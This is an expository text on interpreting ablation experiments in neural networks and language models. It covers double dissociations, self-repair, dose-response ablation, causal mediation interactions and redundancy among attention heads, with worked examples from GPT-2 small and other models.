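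Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology. The two sets of connections do different things, and one could call them modules. So the double dissociation did reveal a real difference between two parts of the network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one part handles abstract words and the other concrete words. Similarly, if ablating some neurons hurts addition more than science questions, those neurons might do something that all the tasks use and addition uses most, rather than something specific to addition.

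A double dissociation can occur even without damage to two different parts, because one of the deficits can come from the training data. McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. When they removed 80 percent of its connections before training, it learned 75 percent of the regular verbs and 22 percent of the exceptions. They trained another copy with every connection in place but left out the regular ending in 60 percent of the cases where it belonged, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. That network learned 38 percent of the regular verbs and 97 percent of the exceptions.

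### Differences in the amount of damage

The apparent pattern can also come from comparing lesions of different sizes. Suppose two tasks depend on a single resource. Accuracy on task 1 falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while accuracy on task 2 stays perfect until half the resource is gone and then collapses. With 60 percent of the resource left, a patient might score 60 on task 1 and 100 on task 2. With 30 percent left, another might score 30 and 0. The first patient scores higher on task 2 than on task 1, and the second does the reverse, although both tasks use the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, and its warning sign is that the less damaged patient does better on both tasks.

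Li and Subramani's neuron circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit contains about 6,900 neurons, while the circuits for the other tasks average about 1,200. Ablating the CopyColors circuit may therefore harm its own task more than ablating another circuit does partly because it removes more neurons. Addition is more convincing evidence of a task-specific circuit. Its circuit has only about 850 neurons, and ablating them eliminates the model's accuracy on addition. The other circuits average about 2,400 neurons, but ablating one of them reduces that accuracy by only roughly 30 percent. The number of neurons removed cannot explain that difference.

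Small networks raise a different problem because a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller network, many individual connections each contributed more to an output than the sum of all contributions, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel. Removing any one of these connections could change the result greatly. Such connections were rare in the larger network. Bullinaria and Chater had found in 1995 that apparent double dissociations became single dissociations as networks became more distributed, and that regular items always survived longer than irregular ones.

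Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network to the tails of a normal distribution. Someone who lesions a network many times and reports the two most contrasting results will find a dissociation whether or not the network has separate parts. Plaut similarly found that the effects of equally severe lesions varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions from single patients. Averaging over many prompts and comparing against all the other tasks, as Li and Subramani did, reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real dissociation.

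### Separate modifiability

The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a stricter criterion in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001). Under this criterion, two parts of a process are modules if an experimenter can change each one without changing the other. Showing this requires two manipulations, one that changes part A but not part B and one that changes B but not A. The simplest test uses what Sternberg calls pure measures, each of which reflects only one of the parts.

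Accuracy on a task reflects everything the network does to produce an answer, not just one circuit. The criterion also requires no effect on the other part, whereas a double dissociation requires only a smaller effect. Even the most selective result in Gemma 2 2B doesn't meet the criterion, because ablating another task's neurons still reduces accuracy on addition by over a quarter. Accuracy could also stay the same when something inside the network has changed, because another component may be enough to maintain it, as in the max(A, B) network.

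Chater's *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's later work, also points out that Sternberg assumes modules and derives the patterns of data they would produce, while experimenters usually have the data and want to know whether there is more than one module. Inferring modules from data is harder because the same patterns may have other causes, as Plaut's network illustrates. Chater concludes that each case has to be judged individually, together with other evidence about the system.

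Parts that pass Sternberg's test may still not be causally separable. For example, the knob and igniter of the gas grill are separately modifiable, but their effects on the flame are not additive.

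## What does the rest of a network do when one part is removed?

When an experimenter ablates an attention head, every later component computes its output from the altered residual stream. Sometimes these outputs offset part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, unlike the recovery of pruned concepts through retraining. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, because a head that contributes a lot in the intact network may seem unimportant if later components compensate for its removal.

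The first known case was the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name mover heads are removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favours networks that still work without any one part.

### Direct and total effects

Self-repair appears as a gap between two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to an answer's score when passed through the final matrix, with the normalisation step held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when an experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute.

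*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network have made up for three fifths of the loss.

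McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt the components that depend on it. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla models, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

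"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also contributed to the recovery. They lowered the score of the most likely answer in the intact model, and lowered it less when an attention layer that favoured that answer was missing.

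At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the later response. Dropout can't fully explain the compensation, because the developers trained this model without it.

Except for the one that compensated, the attention layers hardly changed their direct effects, so McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled. This resembles the weak links in Simon's building, but a layer can keep the same direct effect while passing different information to later layers. The researchers acknowledge that the compensating layer may also have replaced features that other layers needed, which their experiment could not detect.

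### A switch or a fixed relation

McGrath and colleagues use a small causal model to show how ablating a component can have no total effect. An input *u* = 5 sets *x* = *u*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the contribution of a later component.

Under erasure, *f* = −*x*. The output is 0 both in the intact model (5 − 5) and when an experimenter sets *x* to zero (0 + 0). Under self-repair in a narrower sense, *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u*, and otherwise *f* equals *u*. The output is then 5 both in the intact model (5 + 0) and after the ablation (0 + 5).

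The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases. But erasure operates the same way on every run, whereas the second mechanism operates only when *x* is missing. If an experiment compares the intact model with one ablation and records only how much the later component's contribution rose, its results fit either mechanism.

### Heads that suppress copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a fixed relation of this kind in GPT-2 small between earlier components and head L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. On ordinary text, the earlier components often predict that a word from the prompt will occur again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love". L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score as the next prediction, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and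 colleagues removed everything from the head except this behaviour, 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers have predicted. This produces self-repair because removing the earlier prediction also removes the suppression. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads on the indirect object task and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads, which perform copy suppression, accounted for 39 percent of the total change.

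Most of the rest came from backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way to the negative heads. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its score, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both shifts in attention, and each reversal raises the score of "Mary".

The backup heads do not seem to depend much on the predicted name. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' signal that points towards that name in the final matrix, most backup heads barely changed their contributions, so some other part of the signal must control them. The negative heads can also compensate for each other, because ablating L10H7 leaves more for L11H10, the second negative head, to suppress.

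### Self-repair on ordinary text

The earlier studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads in several model families on general text, including a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the later components restored almost nothing, and on others they restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction.

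Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In Pythia models the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so these heads have no later component that could compensate for them. Only the final normalisation step remains. It divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shortens the stream and lowers the factor to *S*′. Dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that is left. For a head in the last layer, the score changes by

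(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original score) + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent change in the normalisation factor offsets 38 percent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. The raw ratios were often extreme, so they limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100 percent to obtain it.

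Part of the self-repair also comes from individual MLP neurons that perform erasure, meaning they normally cancel some of an earlier component's effect. Suppose component P adds 1 to a score and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If P is set to zero, N has nothing to subtract, so the score drops by only 0.3. The final layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 of these MLP neurons. When one head was removed, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

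P and N are causally separable in the sense defined earlier. The score is the sum of their outputs, so changing P from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1 whenever N is held fixed. Ablating P lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 1 because N changes in response. Self-repair alone therefore doesn't show that the effects of two parts aren't additive, since one part may just influence the other.

Because self-repair is noisy and involves different mechanisms, Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They were less worried about its effect on circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation can considerably underestimate their importance and still identify them. Components near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

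### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They propose that later parts of a network already counteract an important component before it is ablated, and that ablation merely stops this counteraction. To test this, they changed the component's value gradually instead of only removing it.

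The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. The outcome was the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true") minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. Each model was tested only on pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

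The parts Ahmad and colleagues studied were directions. Each direction adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a single number called its activation. Most were MLP neurons, and the others came from the output matrices of attention heads and MLP blocks. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict margin.

Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and *a*′ its activation on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2, and their contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Overwriting the activation with a value *v* gives a dose of

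λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

If the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then *m* is 2, Δ is −2, and the formula reduces to λ = *v* − 2. Leaving *v* at 3 gives a dose of +1. Overwriting it with 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Overwriting it with 1 gives a dose of −1, which reverses the difference.

Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, so zero ablation removes the signal and also pushes the activation past the partner's value. For a pair with activations of 2.5 and 1.5, the midpoint is the same but the contrast is half as large, so zero ablation gives a dose of −4. The dose also varies from pair to pair under mean and resample ablation. This could explain part of the noise in earlier studies, where researchers unknowingly applied a different dose on every prompt.

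### Measuring a later direction

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later direction with a second intervention nested inside the first:

1. Run the prompt with the core neuron set to the chosen dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core neuron equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the later direction's activation.
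3. Repeat the first run with this activation written into the later direction, and record how much the margin falls.

The fall in the margin is the later direction's contribution *E*. *E* is positive when the direction supports the right answer in the altered model and negative when it opposes that answer. Both margins come from a model with the same dose, so the core neuron's own effect on the margin cancels out.

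For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

*E* = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about truth. The gain γ measures how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A direction with a negative gain is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

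Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, whose output raises the score of words such as "false", has a constant of −0.393 and a gain of −0.398. At a dose of +1, the line gives −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791, so the neuron counts against the right answer in the intact model. At a dose of 0, the line gives −0.393. The contribution changes sign at λ = −0.99, where −0.393 − 0.398λ = 0, just before the signal is fully reversed. The table compares the line with the measured contributions, averaged over true and false statements.

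| Dose | Value on the line | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| −5 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.59 |

The first two rows were among the data used to fit the line, so their close match is expected. The last three rows lie outside the range of natural activations, where the measured values level off and the line is unreliable.

In a stricter test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line on doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in these measurements, depending on the model. Reaching this accuracy required separate constants for true and false statements. With one constant for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

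Across the four models, the core could influence 81 of the selected directions. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had gains near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

### Compensation without a backup switch

Setting the dose to 0 in the Mistral model removes the core's signal, and the contribution of neuron 8773 rises from −0.79 to −0.39. A researcher would record this as 0.40 of compensation, although the neuron still opposes the right answer and follows the same rule as before. By contrast, the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat while the core's signal weakened, then rise once the signal fell below some level.

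The line can also describe a head that seems idle in the intact model. If its constant is 0.4 and its gain is −0.4, the head contributes 0 at a dose of +1 and 0.4 at a dose of 0, so an ablation would make it look like a reserve that had just started working. Ahmad and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative gains. They also note that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions on this task that grow linearly with the size of a patch.

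Earlier findings fit this picture fairly well. The shifts in attention that McDougall and colleagues described could be gradual, and Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. The name "backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one experiment rather than their function in the network.

If compensation is a standing coupling, researchers could predict it from the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing the vector that each core neuron writes with the vectors that later directions read. Closer alignment tended to go with a larger gain, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment doesn't predict the sign of the gain, and it correlates about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the intact model as with the gain.

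The gains do not make the core neurons separable. In the Mistral model, fully reversing the signal of both core neurons at once changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from reversing each one separately. In the Gemma model, fully reversing both produced a change of 0.43, slightly less than the 0.47 total from reversing them separately (0.34 and 0.13).

### Two results on normalisation

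Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, which seems to conflict with the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda reported. They argue in part that normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign, but many of the counterweights did change sign. In the Gemma model, the multiplier on false statements also stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 at all the doses they checked, while one neuron's contribution more than quadrupled.

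The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, but reversing a neuron's signal replaces one value with another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. On true statements in the Qwen model, strong doses lengthened it. The percentages also measure different things, since one is a share of the ablated head's direct effect and the other is a share of the change in a later direction's contribution.

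Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletion, and they recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed in experiments that delete a component. This weakens their claim to have found the only explanation of self-repair, because normalisation remains a second cause after an ordinary ablation, unrelated to counterweights.

The law also holds only over a limited range of doses. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond full reversal, and zero ablation often gives a dose outside the law's range. In those cases, the law can suggest which way a contribution will move but not by how much. The most striking reversals also required unnatural doses. Of the 53 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues compared predicted and observed changes of sign, 32 changed sign only beyond full reversal.

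Apart from the indirect object circuit, the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose only directions whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not be representative of the rest of the network. But the researchers chose the directions using only the weights, before any dose experiment, so they did not select them for compensating.

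### Why networks compensate

Nobody ablates a language model in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and corrects the errors that remain. If an early head fails to copy a name, the need to copy it is still visible in the stream, and a later head can respond. But they note that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to show self-repair. Counterweights can produce self-repair even if their purpose is not to correct errors. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, and self-repair is a side effect.

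Recovering from a damaged prompt is a different ability from recovering from an ablation. If a typo garbles one of the names in a sentence, every component still computes its output normally, and the other words may make up for the missing information. Ordinary text contains typos, so training can directly reward coping with them. In an ablation, the prompt is intact and the experimenter overwrites a value inside the network, possibly with one that no prompt would produce. A model that copes well with typos may therefore still fail when it loses a single attention head.

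## How much of a measured effect belongs to the component alone?

Noising tests a component while the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and denoising tests it while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. If the component's contribution depends on other components, the two results can differ, and the gap between them is the interaction effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that noising, the usual method, includes this interaction in its result. When researchers use noising, the effect they attribute to a component may therefore depend partly on the rest of the network.

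### Four runs of the network

Measuring the interaction takes four runs. Let *Y*(*r*, *m*) be the output, usually the logit difference. The first number, *r*, is 1 if the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one. The second, *m*, is 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value. *Y*(1, 1) and *Y*(0, 0) are then ordinary runs, *Y*(1, 0) is the noised run, and *Y*(0, 1) is the denoised run. The natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction (INT) are

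NIE = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)

PIE = *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

INT = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a treatment among the routes by which it reaches the outcome. Here the treatment is the change of prompt, and the route is the component. Usage varies, and what Judea Pearl called the natural indirect effect in 2001 is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.

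The table applies the definitions to the two-head network, with head A as the component and head B as the rest of the network.

| Output | *Y*(1, 1) | *Y*(1, 0) | *Y*(0, 1) | *Y*(0, 0) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The interaction is negative for the maximum, because A adds nothing when B is already on, and positive for the product, because A matters only when B is on. Interactions can also reverse an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of Finnish military personnel in which drinking alcohol appeared to make infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones.

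The total effect of changing the prompt, *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0). The pure direct effect is the change produced by the rest of the network while the component keeps its corrupted value. For the product, the pure indirect and pure direct effects are both 0, so the whole effect is interaction and none of it belongs to either head alone.

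The PIE is "pure" only relative to the corrupted prompt. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old NIE becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed, while the interaction (INT) stays the same. The effect she attributes to the component alone therefore depends on which prompt she treats as the baseline.

### A route around every component

In a transformer, the rest of the network can always interact with a component. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream *x* rather than replacing *x*, so the information in *x* reaches later layers both through the head and around it. The route around the head, called its bypass, consists of *x* and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The bypass of an MLP block is the residual stream that the block reads from and adds to.

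Isolating the effect that travels through the head would require *x* to have its clean value where the head reads it and its corrupted value where it continues along the stream. Statisticians call a variable that would need two values at once a recanting witness. In a medical trial, a recanting witness makes it impossible to recover the effect along one route from ordinary experiments, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't. In a neural network, denoising creates the required combination by writing a head's clean output into a corrupted run. Noising leaves the bypass clean, and the nonlinear functions in later layers then combine it with the component's output.

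### How large the interaction can be

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers turn the residual stream into the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ *H̄* δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. *H̄* is the average over this parallelogram of the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, and the curvature is the largest size that matrix reaches. The NIE and the PIE both measure the effect of moving the component from its corrupted to its clean value. The NIE is the slope of Ψ added up along one side of the parallelogram, and the PIE is the slope added up along the opposite side. The two differ only if the slope changes between those sides, so the formula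 uses second derivatives, which measure changes in slope.

Suppose the stream is a single number, the sum of the component's output and its bypass, and the later layers square that sum. If both parts go from 0 to 1 between the prompts, the four runs give 4, 1, 1 and 0. The NIE is 3, the PIE is 1 and the interaction is 2. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. If the prompts are more alike and both parts reach only 0.5, the interaction falls to 0.5.

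The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additively separable over the parallelogram, meaning that

Ψ(*z*₀ + *s*δ_M + *t*δ_B) = *f*(*s*) + *g*(*t*)

for all *s* and *t* between 0 and 1, where *z*₀ is the stream in the corrupted run. This is causal separability, applied to one component and its bypass over the range between two prompts. A linear function meets the condition at any distance, but the converse does not hold. An interaction of zero doesn't prove separability, because the calculation uses only the four corners.

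Vaidyanathan and colleagues also changed the patched value of six heads in GPT-2 small gradually from clean to corrupted. The size of the interaction grew roughly linearly, much like the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues described with their dose law.

### Compiled and trained networks

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, because they wrote the program and so know the right circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found that in 99, no component had an interaction larger than 0.00001 on any pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can therefore interact only if some later operation uses both,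 for example to compare two counts. This means a method can do well on most of these networks without having to handle interactions.

Trained language models differ from this by an amount that depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and again by PIE, then correlated the two rankings (1 means identical order). In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 for indirect object sentences with the two names swapped, and 0.509 when the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names.

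The correlation was even lower in larger models on the tasks with more distant prompts. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

The bound explains why similar prompts give similar rankings, since both changes are then small. It may also explain why Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that the NIE and PIE were about equal on sentences that differed only in a pronoun. They assumed no interaction in their analysis.

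*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, on 71 pairs of prompts, noising two attention layers damaged the behaviour much more than denoising them restored it. This gap, a positive interaction in the terms used here, suggests that the layers are more necessary than sufficient.

### Two rankings of one circuit

The circuit for indirect objects shows which heads each ranking misses. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted sentence uses unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

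| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
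| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Putting the clean output of L9H9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Removing that output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. The noising result is even more misleading for L9H6, a name mover whose removal raises the logit difference by 0.473. A researcher who ranks heads by NIE would put L9H6 third from last, next to the negative name movers.

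Ranking by NIE puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but ranking by PIE puts only L5H5 there. These heads supply information to the name movers and help to detect a repeated name. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads in it has almost no effect.

Using more similar prompts would reduce the disagreement but could hide part of the circuit. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the NIE and PIE rankings nearly match, but both omit important heads. None of the four induction heads is in the top 26 by NIE, not even L5H5, which ranked second when the names were unrelated.

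The PIE also varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than its average.

### Removing several components at once

Researchers often rank components one at a time and then remove them in groups. For two components, the effect of noising both is

NIE(A and B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate measurements miss. A larger group has a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For 26 heads, that is about 67 million terms.

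A network with three heads shows why pairs and larger groups need separate terms. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two heads are on and 0 otherwise. In the clean run all three are on, and removing one changes nothing, so each NIE is 0. In the corrupted run all three are off, and restoring one changes nothing, so each PIE is 0. Each INT is therefore also 0. But removing any two heads from the clean run lowers the output by 1, so each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of 1. Removing all three heads also lowers the output by 1. Since the pair terms add up to 3, the term for the trio must be −2 to give a total of 1.

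The signs of INT and xINT are easy to confuse because the two measures subtract in opposite orders. INT is a component's effect with the rest of the network clean, minus its effect with the rest corrupted. xINT is a component's effect with its partner ablated, minus its effect with the partner intact. If two heads both help the output, redundancy makes INT negative and xINT positive. In the two-head network, INT is −1 and xINT is +1 when the output is the maximum of the two heads, and both signs flip when it is their product.

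The formula also applies to two groups of heads. For the indirect object circuit and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small, whose separate ablations cost 4.75 and 1.44 in logit difference, the cross-interaction is −2.52. The expected loss from ablating all 144 heads is therefore

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. The 118 heads help the model by 1.44 while the circuit is intact. After the circuit has gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. This was not due to a few unusual sentences, because on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone.

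The figure of 1.44 also measures faithfulness, since it is the performance the model loses when everything outside the circuit is ablated. This test measures what the outside heads contribute while the circuit works, but not what they do when the circuit is ablated.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases in which removing a cause makes no difference. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The breaking is overdetermined, so removing one throw would not have prevented it, yet it seems wrong to conclude that neither throw broke the bottle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time risk drawing the same conclusion about the components of a neural network.

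His example has two neurons that both excite a third, whose activation levels off. Suppose the third neuron reaches 0.90 with one input and 0.95 with both. Removing either input lowers its activation by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. A researcher who keeps only components whose individual removal has an effect above some threshold may discard both neurons. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that an intervention with no effect on behaviour doesn't prove that the activations played no causal role.

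In preemption, one cause stops another from acting. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Mueller counts backup heads as examples of preemption, and he expected simple ablations to find the main component and miss the backup.

For the name movers in GPT-2 small, noising gives nearly the opposite result. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report an NIE of 0.14 for the name movers as a group and 0.74 for their backups. They then averaged over runs in which they held some later heads at their clean values to stop those heads from compensating. This gave 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. In the philosophy of causation, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) likewise describes how to hold part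 of the context fixed while testing a cause. It calls the fixed variables "witnesses", a term unrelated to "recanting witnesses".

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. Later results for the Greater-Than task fit a milder form of redundancy. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP block of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two blocks partly replace each other, but a researcher testing them separately would still have detected both effects.

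Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as ablating components that are on, and keeping a component if either intervention has an effect. This method finds both heads in the maximum and both in the product, but none of the heads in the network that needs two out of three.

### Where AND and OR stop fitting

Heimersheim and Nanda compare heads that depend on one another in series to an AND gate, and backup heads to an OR gate. This comparison matches the sign of INT in the two-head network.

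In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third structure, ADDER, for effects that add up. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on the indirect object task, they removed one or two connections leading to the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

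The labels depend on how the researcher sets up the search. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore compare circuits of equal size. Even then, one search method found about equal numbers of the three types, while another found far more ADDER connections, so the proportions depend partly on the search method.

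Measurements of pairs of heads in GPT-2 small support part of the AND reading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so each head mattered less when the other was removed.

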